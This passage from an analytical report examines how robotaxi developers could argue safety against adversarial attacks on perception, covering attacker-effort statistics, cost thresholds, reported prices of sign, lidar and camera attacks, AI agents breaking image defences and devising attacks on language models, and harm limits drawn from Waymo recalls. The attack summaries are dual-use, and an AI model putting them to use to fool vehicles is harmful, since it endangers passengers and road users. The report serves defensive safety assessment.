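where p<sub>pre</sub> and p<sub>post</sub> are the probabilities of causing harm after a given time without and with safeguards. The attacker makes the same progress, only later, and some people will have given up by then.

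Suppose a novice who gets 100 answers has a 10 percent chance of success, fewer answers give no chance, and more do not improve it. Getting 100 answers takes 50 days without safeguards and 80 days with them. If 40 percent of novices would persist for 50 days but only 10 percent for 80, the safeguards cut the risk by three quarters. The expected number of successes falls from 0.8 to 0.2 with 20 attempts a year, and from 8 to 2 with 200.

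The number of successes depends on how many people try, although the reduction of three quarters does not. Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate the number of attempts and the time people are willing to spend, and so include the stage that Littlewood and colleagues left out. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and concede that some of its assumptions are false, although they think developers can make all of them cautious. Their numerical results come from example settings, not from measured hours.

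Clymer and colleagues also have the developer keep testing after release, because someone may publish a method that makes evasion easy. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after such a method appears, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. That is soon enough because an attacker needs weeks or months of further work to cause the harm. They say the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem. Attacks on vehicle perception are fast in this sense, since anyone with a working pattern can print it and put it up the same day.

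### Five test teams

Suppose a robotaxi developer hires five teams to find a printed patch that hides a stop sign from the car. Three succeed, after 40, 90 and 200 hours. The other two reach the agreed limit of 300 hours without success.

| Hours spent by each team | Share of teams still without a working patch |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 100% |
| 40 to 90 | 80% |
| 90 to 200 | 60% |
| 200 to 300 | 40% |
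| Over 300 | Unknown, but at most 40% |

The median is 200 hours, the middle of the five values, no matter how long the last two teams would have needed. The mean is unknown because it depends on those two times. It would be about 186 hours if both teams had succeeded just after the limit, 4,066 hours if each had needed 10,000 hours, and infinite if either would never have succeeded.

An analyst who assumes a constant hazard rate can still estimate a mean by dividing total effort by the number of successes, which gives 930/3 = 310 hours. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 110 to 1,500 hours and does not account for the possibility that the rate is not constant. For a fleet with identical software, the first success matters more than the typical one. If the rate is constant, ten such teams working separately would produce their first success after an average of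 31 hours each.

The median of 200 hours is also uncertain because it comes from only five teams. If they are a random sample of comparable teams, each has a 50 percent chance of needing longer than the true median. The chance that all five do is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. The developer can therefore be 97 percent confident that the true median is at least 40 hours, the time of the fastest team. Confidence that it is at least 90 hours is only 81 percent. An assessor who requires 95 percent confidence should therefore accept only 40 hours, a fifth of the estimate.

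Even if the median is estimated reliably, half of comparable teams would need less time than that. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of such teams need more than 40 hours, the developer would need 29 teams to work for 40 hours without success, since 0.9<sup>29</sup> is just under 5 percent.

None of these figures puts a lower limit on the time a better team would need. A group that has already broken a similar detector might finish in four hours, which would be consistent with all five results. The developer could record each team's experience and check whether the more experienced teams were faster, but three successes are too few to establish a trend, and extending one to a team better than all five would be guesswork. Clymer and colleagues take a safer approach, in which the developer hires testers at least as capable as the attackers in the threat model and makes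 no claim about anyone more capable.

An assessor could check the claim that at least half of all teams with stated experience and equipment, using only what was public on a stated date, need more than 40 hours to succeed. One new team that succeeds in 10 hours would not refute it, because the claim allows for some fast teams. Five new teams all succeeding within 40 hours would be strong evidence against it, because the chance of that would be at most 1 in 32 if the claim were true. Refuting a claim about a median therefore takes more evidence than refuting a claim that no patch works, which takes only one working patch.

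Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as effort. Given the difficulties at Chalmers, it would be sensible to log working hours, computing time and spending separately, and to include planning and practice on other systems. A claim about attacker effort, like one about attacker capability, should lapse when anyone publishes a working method.

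## Cost thresholds for attacks on vehicle perception

A developer who has measured an attacker's hours can convert them into money, add the attacker's other expenses and compare the total with a limit. The rule would be to accept the vehicle if the cheapest attack that causes a stated harm costs more than a set amount:

min<sub>a ∈ A</sub> c(a) > T,

where A is the set of all attacks that cause the harm, c(a) is the cost of attack a, and T is the threshold. For example, the developer might claim that nobody can make a robotaxi run a stop sign for less than $100,000. Nobody has to estimate how often attacks will happen, and dollars mean more to most people than the feasibility points in the automotive standard.

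### What an attacker pays for

Researchers mostly report the price of equipment, which is only part of the cost of an attack. An attacker also needs skill, time to develop the attack, and usually a vehicle or a similar system to test it on. Each use on the road adds further expense and a risk of arrest.

Suppose development costs F and each placement costs v. If the police catch the attacker with probability q each time, and the attacker would pay L to avoid arrest, n uses cost

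F + n(v + qL).

If the chance of arrest per use (q) is 1 percent and the loss from an arrest (L) is $100,000, the risk of arrest adds $1,000 to each use, which is 20 times a placement cost of $50. It adds almost nothing for an attacker who doesn't care about prison or who will have left the country before an arrest could happen.

Some recent methods reduce demands on the attacker that equipment prices don't include. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on sign recognition that uses infrared light, which people cannot see. The attacker needs no access to the vehicle's neural network. They have to be at the sign only to install the device and can switch it on remotely later, so there is less time for anyone to notice. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) describes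 patches optimised over several detectors at once to make them work on unfamiliar ones too. If this works on production cars, the attacker can avoid buying a test vehicle.

Some attacks require new preparation at each location. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) targets localisation software, which works out where the vehicle is. The attacker first has to record the victim's route and calculate where along it the software is most vulnerable, and would have to repeat this survey for another route. The attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular algorithms that used lidar alone.

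### Reported prices

Cheap attacks on vehicle perception date back to at least 2015. Pham and Xiong (2020), in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, cite a lidar attack from that year that cost $49.90. A review of 71 papers, *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), put camera attacks with stickers at under $100 and some radar attacks at over $10,000. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, disrupted lidars with electromagnetic interference, using setups that cost $168 and $2,300.

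Two attacks from 2025 cost less than either of those setups. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit et al., 2025) describes an attack that makes sign-recognition software report a sign of the attacker's choice. It costs less than $50 and takes only tens of seconds to set up. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla et al., 2025) describes a lidar attack that costs about $60 and uses no electronics.

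| Year | Target | Reported effect | Reported total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Lidar | Counterfeit echoes | $49.90 | Pham and Xiong |
| By 2022 | Camera | Misread signs, missed obstacles | Under $100 | Xu and colleagues |
| By 2022 | Radar | False or displaced obstacles | Over $10,000 | Xu and colleagues |
| 2024 | Lidar | Wrong distances, missing objects, shutdown | $168 | Jin and colleagues |
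| 2024 | Lidar | The same, plus false objects | $2,300 | Jin and colleagues |
| 2025 | Camera | Sign misread as one the attacker chose | Under $50 | Zimmer and colleagues |
| 2025 | Lidar on a test vehicle | False obstacle, emergency braking | About $60 | Yahia and colleagues |

These totals exclude wages and the cost of the researchers' laboratories. Jin and colleagues discovered the weaknesses with expensive equipment and built the two cheap setups afterwards. An attacker starting from nothing would have paid much more than $168, though one who has read their paper may not have to.

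Most of the totals also cover the cost of affecting a sensor or a detector, not of causing a crash. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 121 papers and stressed that a false measurement causes harm only if it survives sensor fusion and every later stage of the software. For example, Jin and colleagues caused distance errors of up to 10 centimetres, but five detection models kept more than 92 percent of their normal precision. They had not tried any of their attacks on a commercial autonomous vehicle.

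The $60 attack comes closer to demonstrating a stated harm, because it made an experimental vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware brake hard for an obstacle that wasn't there. That vehicle fails any cost threshold above $60 for causing an unnecessary emergency stop, at least once the method is known, but the experiment does not establish what it would cost to cause a death.

### Query budgets

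An attacker without access to a detector's internals may still be able to submit images and read its confidence scores. The number of queries is then part of the cost of developing the attack. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a small patch and enlarges it only when the search stalls.

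| Detector | Images on which the patch worked | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 1,079 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 177 |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 290 |

The paper compares its attack with a 2023 attack that needed about 110,000 queries, and claims a more than thousandfold improvement. That claim relies on a median of 49 queries for YOLOv5, but the paper's own results give 1,079, which would make the improvement about a hundredfold. The comparison is also uneven because the older attack produced one patch for many images, while the new one makes a separate patch for each image. An attacker who wants one patch for many junctions may still prefer the older method.

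Querying a copy of the detector takes almost no time or money, but querying a real car takes much more. If every query required a five-minute drive past a sign, 1,079 queries would take 90 hours and 110,000 would take more than a year of driving day and night. A production car also may not reveal its confidence scores. A developer can therefore make an attack harder by keeping the software and its scores away from outsiders, but this no longer helps if someone obtains a copy or develops an attack on another model that also works on this one.

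The attacker can also use fewer queries by accepting a more conspicuous patch. When the attack started with a large patch, the median for YOLOv5 fell to 133 queries, but the success rate also fell to 71.1 percent. A claim about attacker effort should therefore include a limit on how noticeable the attack may be.

### One use or a thousand

Suppose a pattern that hides stop signs from a robotaxi costs $200,000 to develop and $50 to put up, leaving aside the risk of arrest. The cost per use depends on how many times the attacker uses it:

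| Number of uses | Total cost | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,050 | $200,050 |
| 10 | $200,500 | $20,050 |
| 100 | $205,000 | $2,050 |
| 1,000 | $250,000 | $250 |
| Any number, after someone publishes the pattern | $50 per use | $50 |

With a threshold of $10,000 per use, the vehicle passes if the attacker plans 20 uses and fails if the attacker plans 21. Since the cars in a fleet run the same software, the attacker has little technical reason to stop at 20.

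Development cost and cost per use are better stated separately. The development cost determines who can afford to carry out the attack first, and the cost per use determines how far it can spread afterwards. A single threshold on their sum would treat an attack that costs $200,000 to develop and $50 to repeat much like one that costs $50 to develop and $200,000 to repeat, even though only the first could become popular among teenagers.

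Code for an attack could realistically be published. Zimmer, Nagata, MohajerAnsari and their colleagues have all released code, and *Beyond Crash* also has public code. Releasing code helps developers test defences, and code for a research model may need a lot of work before it fools a particular car. But a claim that an attack costs $200,000 should not rely on every attacker having to pay for the development again.

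### How AI changes the cost of development

AI can reduce the cost of the skilled work an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues explain that inexpensive algorithms have long been better than people at finding images that defeat a defence. The expensive part was paying an expert to understand the defence and write code to attack it. Against language models, however, human experts still routinely did better than automated methods as of October 2025.

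*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do the expert's job of defeating image defences. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified versions from a course. An AI agent received the code for each defence and had to produce altered images that defeated it. The agent first got the defence running, then made its calculations usable for a gradient-based search, tried a simple one-step attack, and finally ran a stronger, many-step attack. It succeeded if the defended classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

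In the first version of the study, the best model broke 21 percent of the research defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13 percent of them and 75 percent of the course versions, at an average cost of $0.51 per defence attempted. At that price, each research defence it broke cost about $4 in model fees. Many failures had little to do with security. For example, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a software library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have.

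In the final version, later in 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 percent of the research defences and a combination of agents broke 37 percent. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures are better read as a minimum for what AI can do now. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents had invented algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models.

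None of these results shows how much it would cost to fool a car's perception system. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had the defence's source code and could change the pixels directly, whereas an attacker on the road may have to guess how the software works and print the attack pattern. AI also does not make a test vehicle cheaper or reduce the penalty for being caught.

Suppose the $200,000 in the example consists of $120,000 for skilled labour, $60,000 for a test vehicle and $20,000 for equipment. If AI replaces 90 percent of the labour at negligible cost, development still costs $12,000 + $60,000 + $20,000 = $92,000. This reduction of just over half takes the vehicle from well above a $100,000 threshold to below it, although the vehicle itself hasn't changed. If the attacker can also rent a car for an afternoon instead of buying one, that removes most of the remaining cost.

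### Setting the threshold at the attacker's gain

An economist might set T just above what an attacker could gain, so that an attack would be unprofitable. The gain can be large. *Beyond Crash* describes an attack that leads a vehicle to a destination the attacker chooses while the vehicle appears to drive normally, and mentions vehicles carrying cash or politically sensitive passengers as possible targets. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 simulated routes.

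The developer could at least try to estimate an extortionist's expected gain. If each of the 5,000 robotaxis in the hypothetical fleet earns $200 a day, suspending the service loses $1 million a day. An extortionist who demands $5 million and has a 10 percent chance of getting it expects to gain $500,000. The pattern that costs $200,050 would be worth buying, so the vehicle fails the cost threshold.

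The gains to pranksters and states are harder to price. A prankster may value the amusement at $100, so they would not develop the pattern but might well put up a published one for $50. A state that wants to disrupt a rival's transport or kill a particular passenger may value the result at many millions of dollars, and no plausible vehicle would pass a threshold set that high.

### Comparing the attack with a stone or a missing sign

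An alternative is to require that a perception attack cost at least as much as causing the same harm by cruder means. People can already throw stones from bridges and remove stop signs, and regulators approve ordinary cars anyway. The argument is that if fooling a robotaxi costs more than throwing a stone, the new technology has not given attackers a cheaper way to cause harm.

This comparison is a sensible check against demanding perfection. But stones are free, so every vehicle would pass if the comparison covered only equipment costs, however easy the vehicle was to fool. It also has to include the risk of arrest and the number of vehicles each attack reaches.

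If the risk of arrest costs an attacker $1,000 each time they throw a stone or put up a published pattern, a stone costs $1,000 for each car it threatens. Putting up the pattern costs $1,050, but if 1,000 robotaxis pass it before someone takes it down, that is $1.05 per car. Including the $200,000 for development raises the cost to about $201 per car, a fifth of the cost of the stone.

Removing a stop sign is a fairer comparison, because it also threatens every car that passes. It might cost about as much per car as the published pattern. But a robotaxi's map may still show the sign, and a road crew is more likely to notice a missing sign than a subtle change to one. The developer could make the same vehicle pass or fail by choosing a different crude attack for the comparison, so a regulator would have to specify which one to use.

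### Bounties and Schechter's cost to break

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in it. A developer could use a market to estimate this cost by offering a reward and raising it until someone reported a weakness. The final reward would indicate what it cost to find one, and an unclaimed reward would suggest that finding one cost more than the amount offered.

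The proposal is valuable because its evidence comes from the failure of everyone who might have wanted the reward, rather than the failure of one team. Andy Ozment's *Bug Auctions* (2004) analyzes the scheme as an auction and suggests ways to protect it against manipulation, but still finds fundamental problems with the concept. One problem is that a tester who has found a weakness gains by waiting for the reward to rise, unless they fear someone else will report it first. If few people have the skills to fool a driving system, the final reward could be far above the cost of finding the weakness.

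An unclaimed reward can also be misleading because testers may fail. Suppose a search costs $50,000 and has a 20 percent chance of success. Testers would spend an average of $250,000 per success, so a $200,000 reward could remain unclaimed indefinitely because they would expect to lose money. But a lucky attacker would have a working pattern after spending $50,000. The reward is evidence about average spending per success, while the threshold rule concerns the cheapest attack.

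The price that criminals or governments would pay for an exploit is a poor measure of what it costs to develop. Brokers and contests pay for weaknesses in phones and browsers, but there is no comparable open market for patterns that fool vehicles. Prices also depend on demand, so if nobody wants to buy a way to confuse a robotaxi, its market price may be close to zero even if it would be very expensive to develop.

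For the pattern that costs $200,000 to develop, the rules lead to different verdicts:

| Rule | Prankster | Extortionist | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost exceeds the attacker's gain | Passes until publication, then fails | Fails if the expected gain is $500,000 | Fails at almost any cost |
| Cost is at least that of cruder means | Passes, since a traffic cone is cheaper | Fails against stones, may pass against a missing sign | May pass, but ignores the value of secrecy |
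| Nobody has claimed a $200,000 reward | Reassuring until publication | Weak evidence, since the expected gain is larger than the reward | Almost no evidence |

A cost threshold works best against people with little money and no access to a published method. It is much less useful against an organised attacker, and a state may be willing to pay more for an attack that looks like a software fault than for one that is obviously sabotage.

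### Known attacks give only an upper bound

Let K be the set of attacks that researchers have found and priced. Since K is only part of A,

min<sub>a ∈ A</sub> c(a) ≤ min<sub>a ∈ K</sub> c(a).

The cost of the cheapest known attack is therefore an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest possible attack, but the developer needs a lower bound to satisfy the rule. Even if a search finds no attack cheaper than $200,000, a cheaper one may still exist.

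The upper bound on an attack's cost can fall sharply, as infrared attacks on signs show. Zimmer and colleagues report that projectors precise enough to produce a chosen misreading cost tens of thousands of dollars. Earlier researchers reduced the cost to thousands by using lasers, but they could not choose what the software would misread the sign as. The 2025 attack produced a chosen misreading for less than $50. An assessor who had approved a vehicle because targeted infrared attacks cost at least $10,000 would have overestimated the minimum cost by a factor of more than 200, even though every published price was accurate.

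In their review, Xu and colleagues point out that attacks on different sensors can often cause the same dangerous behaviour, so an attacker can choose whichever sensor is most convenient. A developer who makes the camera ten times as expensive to fool gains nothing if the lidar was already the cheaper target. They also identified 103 ways false sensor data could lead to dangerous behaviour in robotic vehicles. Researchers had demonstrated 26 of them, and nobody had considered the other 77. Published prices may therefore cover only a small part of A.

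A developer could try to set a lower bound on the cost of an attack by adding up the expenses that no attacker can avoid, but there are few of them. An attacker can rent a test vehicle or use a transferable attack, borrow equipment, and download someone else's code. The attacker must still place something near a road, which costs a few dollars and carries some risk. A proof can rule out a class of cheap attacks, such as patches below a certain size, but it leaves the cost of every other attack unknown.

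### What an assessor could check

The threshold claim is easy to refute in principle. A team would have to cause the stated harm for less than T and document its spending. An assessor can commission a team to try this before deployment. If the team fails, the assessor learns only that this team did not succeed within its budget, which does not establish a lower bound on the cost of causing the harm.

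Assessors may also disagree about how much an attack costs. If a team succeeds after 1,200 hours of work, the labour costs $24,000 at a student's wage of $20 an hour and $240,000 at a consultant's rate of $200. With a threshold of $100,000, the vehicle fails at the student's wage but passes at the consultant's rate. Assessors would need common rules for wages, for equipment the team already owns, and for valuing the risk of arrest, which testers working with permission do not face.

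The threshold claim, like a claim about attacker effort, should lapse when anyone publishes a working method. It should also lapse when a new AI model can do substantially more of the development work, which could happen several times a year.

A developer could meet all four tests by making the narrower claim that a named outside team, given $100,000 to spend at agreed wages and the best AI tools available on a stated date, failed to make the car run a stop sign. The assessor can verify the accounts, repeat the exercise with another team and require a new attempt after each major software or AI release. But the claim covers only one team's attempt, and the next team might succeed for $50.

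## Limiting the harm from an attack that succeeds

The next attack might cost only $50, so a developer can also prepare for one that succeeds. In a harm-limit claim, the developer promises that harm will stay below a stated limit, no matter what fools the perception system. The developer doesn't need to list possible attacks or estimate how often people will attempt them.

The limit cannot be zero, because a moving car that fails to detect a pedestrian in its path will hit them. But the developer can limit both factors in this formula:

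harm at one attacked site = number of failures × average harm per failure.

Limits on speed, braking and steering reduce the harm per failure, and a fast response across the fleet reduces the number of failures.

### Limits on speed, braking and steering

Capping the car's speed by road type helps even when the car's data shows no problem. A car at 20 mph has a quarter of the kinetic energy of one at 40 mph. The developer might cap speed at 20 mph near schools and 30 mph on other city streets, and keep the cars off motorways. Driving at 20 mph instead of 30 would lengthen a three-mile trip from six minutes to nine. An assessor can check the cap by feeding the planner false perception data on a test track. But the cap depends on the car correctly identifying its road, and an attack that shifts its estimated position by a few metres might make it apply the higher cap of a road alongside.

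Braking limits protect against false obstacles but make real ones more dangerous. Suppose a robotaxi at 30 mph brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the most that tyres allow on a dry road. A driver behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs a gap of about 20 metres to avoid a collision. If the robotaxi brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, the same driver, still braking at 8, needs only about 5 metres. But the robotaxi then takes 30 metres to stop instead of 11, so it would hit a real obstacle 20 metres ahead at about 17 mph.

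Hard braking is a problem even without an attacker. In March 2025, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled the software of 258 vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly hard, for example when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind, according to NHTSA's recall notice. NHTSA found that Zoox's automated cars had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. HORIBA MIRA also lists hard braking as a direct hazard to passengers.

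Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree before the car brakes hard would keep an attacker from causing emergency stops by fooling one sensor, but it could also prevent necessary stops. Steering limits involve the same trade-off. If the car may leave its lane only when two sensors confirm that the next lane is free, one false reading can't send it into oncoming traffic, but a fault in either sensor can keep it from swerving around a child.

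### Stopping when sensors disagree

Many automated vehicles already stop when they cannot continue safely. Interiano (2026) told a US senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a driverless truck's request for remote assistance, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A developer could require a similar manoeuvre when the sensors disagree.

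Where the vehicle stops affects its safety. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Safety and Security in Automated Driving* discusses an industry white paper that lists an emergency stop among its "minimal risk" manoeuvres, and calls this surprising because the paper lists a "safe stop" separately. The objection is reasonable, since a car that stops abruptly in a fast lane may be in more danger than one that continues slowly to the hard shoulder.

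A car that stops when its sensors disagree is not protected against an attack that deceives all of them in the same way. It will also sometimes stop unnecessarily when nobody is attacking. If the hypothetical fleet stopped unnecessarily once every 10,000 miles, it would do so 25,000 times a year. If one in 1,000 of those stops injured someone, there would be 25 injuries a year. The developer can measure the rate of unnecessary stops before deployment, with safety drivers in the cars, but measuring the injury rate would take much more driving.

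### Counting failures at one attacked site

Suppose someone alters a stop sign so that some robotaxis drive through it. The expected number of failures is

failures = vehicles passing per hour × chance of failure × hours until response.

If 20 robotaxis pass each hour, each has a 30 percent chance of failure, and the operator takes six hours to respond, the expected number of failures is 20 × 0.3 × 6 = 36. If the operator responds in half an hour, it is 3.

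| Time until response | Failures at a 30% chance | Failures at a 100% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 144 | 480 |
| 6 hours | 36 | 120 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 10 |
| 2 minutes | 0.2 | 0.7 |

An operator that already runs cars in a city can count how many pass each junction, and a new operator can cap that number in its routing software. Track tests can measure how likely known attacks are to cause a failure, but a new attack may work better, so a cautious developer would assume a 100 percent chance.

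The response time is how long the operator takes to notice the attack, decide what to do and keep other cars away. An assessor can measure the last two steps before deployment by unexpectedly reporting a mock attack to the operator and timing the response. The time needed to notice a real attack is harder to measure. With six failures an hour, the first occurs after ten minutes on average. If the staff recognise a pattern only after the third failure, they start to respond after half an hour on average.

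A fast response does not prevent the first failure, which may be all an attacker needs to harm a particular passenger. Only the limits on speed, braking and steering can reduce the harm from that first failure. An attacker can also alter many signs at once. With 100 similar sites, a response within half an hour would still allow three failures at each, or 300 in total.

### How quickly operators have responded

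Recalls are the best available evidence on response times, although none of these involved an attacker. Waymo has recalled cars for passing stopped school buses (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), driving onto a flooded road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and entering closed freeway lanes (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the lane problem returned in the autumn.

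| Problem | First known event | Driving restricted | Software fix on all affected cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | No restriction reported | 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development on 6 May |
| Closed freeway lanes, Phoenix | 11 April 2026 | 20 April or later | 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, Bay Area | 18 May 2026 | 19 May | 29 June 2026 |
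| Closed freeway lanes again | Between 1 October and 6 November 2026 | 11 November | Freeway service still suspended on 30 November |

Waymo restricted driving much faster than it repaired the software. On the day of the flood incident, it began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from risky roads. The school-bus fix took 56 days from the first known event, and the freeway fix took 42 days from the Bay Area events. An operator under attack would therefore have to rely on restrictions at first.

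Even a same-day restriction could be too slow for the attacked stop sign, where 24 hours would allow 144 failures. The recall reports give dates but no times, so an assessor cannot tell whether a "same day" response took one hour or twenty. An operator might respond faster to an obvious attack on one junction than to a flaw that could appear anywhere.

The school-bus case also shows how long it can take to recognise a pattern. Waymo caught the first known event through field monitoring, but its engineers did not identify the behaviour until October, after the number of events had risen. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, the last on 14 November, when the fix was already reaching the fleet.

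The repair to the freeway software did not solve the problem. Waymo resumed freeway service on 25 June, but its cars had eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company also suspended freeway service elsewhere. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before service resumes in the state.

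Remote assistance is much faster, but someone or something has to alert the staff. Waymo told the same senator that agents respond to a car's request with advice in "a matter of seconds" on average. The agents do not watch the cars continuously, and nothing would prompt a car that has missed a stop sign to request help. A collision does trigger an alert, which Waymo designed to reach staff in about a tenth of a second. An attack that makes cars run a stop sign without crashing could therefore continue for hours.

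Assessors know little about how well remote assistance works in practice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help. They all said their cars would reject dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo had passed a stopped school bus after receiving incorrect information from a remote agent.

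Assessors could use California's new rules as a benchmark. Operators must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. If the operator met the two-minute limit at the attacked sign, only 0.2 failures would be expected after the order, and nearly all the failures would happen before anyone noticed the attack.

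### Stopping a car as the goal of an attack

A car that stops when in doubt gives attackers an easy way to stop it. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) calls this semantic denial of service, in which an attacker makes the driving software so cautious that the car abandons its task or performs it badly. The car may make an emergency stop, stop permanently, or give up a necessary turn or lane change. The paper warns that this can also be dangerous, for example if the car brakes hard on a motorway exit or forces other drivers into the oncoming lane.

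Robotaxis have obstructed emergency services even without an attacker. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, as the company and emergency officials confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). A police officer moved the car within two minutes of reaching it, and officials said it had not significantly hindered the response (The Texas Tribune, 2026). San Francisco's fire chief complained that Waymos often blocked fire stations and that "their default is to freeze" (*Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*). In July, NHTSA described a clear pattern of interference with first responders and, in a letter to developers, rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

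The harm from stopped cars depends on how long each one blocks the road. If six robotaxis an hour stop at an attacked junction and each takes two minutes to clear, an average of 0.2 cars are blocking the road at any time. If each takes an hour, the average is six, which could easily close the street.

Stopping the whole fleet is riskier still. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for more than 3,000 cars in February 2026. If 3,000 cars requested help at once and each request took an agent 30 seconds, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. The backlog during the San Francisco power cut suggests this could happen. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that when Baidu's robotaxis stopped there, some passengers were stranded for hours and videos showed other vehicles running into stationary cars.

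An operator should be able to close one junction or one type of road to its cars without stopping all of them. The harm limit should also count blocked roads and injuries from hard braking. Otherwise, the developer could meet it by making the cars stop more often.

### A layered argument for the hypothetical fleet

A developer can combine a harm limit with other claims, so that each covers some of what the others leave out. For stop signs in daylight, the safety case for the 5,000 robotaxis might contain four layers:

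1. **Worst case:** no printed sticker of up to 30 by 30 centimetres on a stop sign makes the car miss it.
2. **Attacker capability:** two computer-vision experts with a production car, published information and listed equipment cannot hide the sign by any other method within four weeks.
3. **Harm limit:** if someone hides a sign anyway, at most ten robotaxis drive through that junction before the operator diverts the rest, and none exceeds 25 mph.
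4. **Monitoring and expiry:** the operator checks whether cars stop at every mapped stop sign. The argument expires after six months, at the next perception release, or when anyone demonstrates an attack that defeats one of the other layers.

The harm limit assumes that every attack works on every car and that the operator responds within half an hour. The routing software would have to let no more than ten robotaxis through the junction in any half hour, because an average of 20 an hour would sometimes exceed that limit.

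| Layer | Evidence | Weakest assumption | Attack that could defeat it along with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | A proof that the assessor can rerun | The attacker changes nothing outside the sticker | Light projected over the whole sign, which may also defeat the capability claim |
| Attacker capability | Failed attempts by an outside team | The team is as good as a real attacker with the same resources | A secret new method that also leaves no trace in the perception logs |
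| Harm limit | Track tests of the speed cap and unannounced response drills | Staff notice the attack soon enough | Attacks on many signs at once, which could overwhelm the monitoring staff too |
| Monitoring and expiry | Planted test failures and an audit of the logs | The monitor still works when perception fails | False position data, which could hide missed signs and raise the speed cap |

The layers may not fail independently, just as the two pumps with a shared cause of failure did not, so multiplying their failure rates could badly underestimate the risk. If the first three layers each fail against 10 percent of attempted attacks, one attack in 1,000 defeats all three when the failures are independent, but one in ten does when the same attacks defeat each of them.

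The most dangerous shared weakness arises when a monitor relies on the perception system it is supposed to check. If projected light hides a stop sign, the car's perception log won't record the sign, so a monitor that uses only that log can't detect the miss. A monitor that compares wheel speed with a map of stop signs could still detect that the car did not stop. This check doesn't work for pedestrians because they are not on any map. The assessor should give the test team the whole safety argument and ask for one attack that defeats several layers, because testing each layer separately could miss such an attack.

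If 2 percent of cars that run a stop sign kill someone, an attack that causes ten such failures kills an average of 0.2 people. Estimating deaths per year would again require knowing how often attacks happen, but the developer can instead state the limit per attack and ask the regulator whether it is acceptable.

A safety case may prove wrong before its expiry date. Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again within five months of resuming service with the repaired software, so a claim that the repair worked, valid for six months, would have been false before it expired. The safety case should therefore also expire as soon as monitoring finds a failure that it was supposed to rule out.
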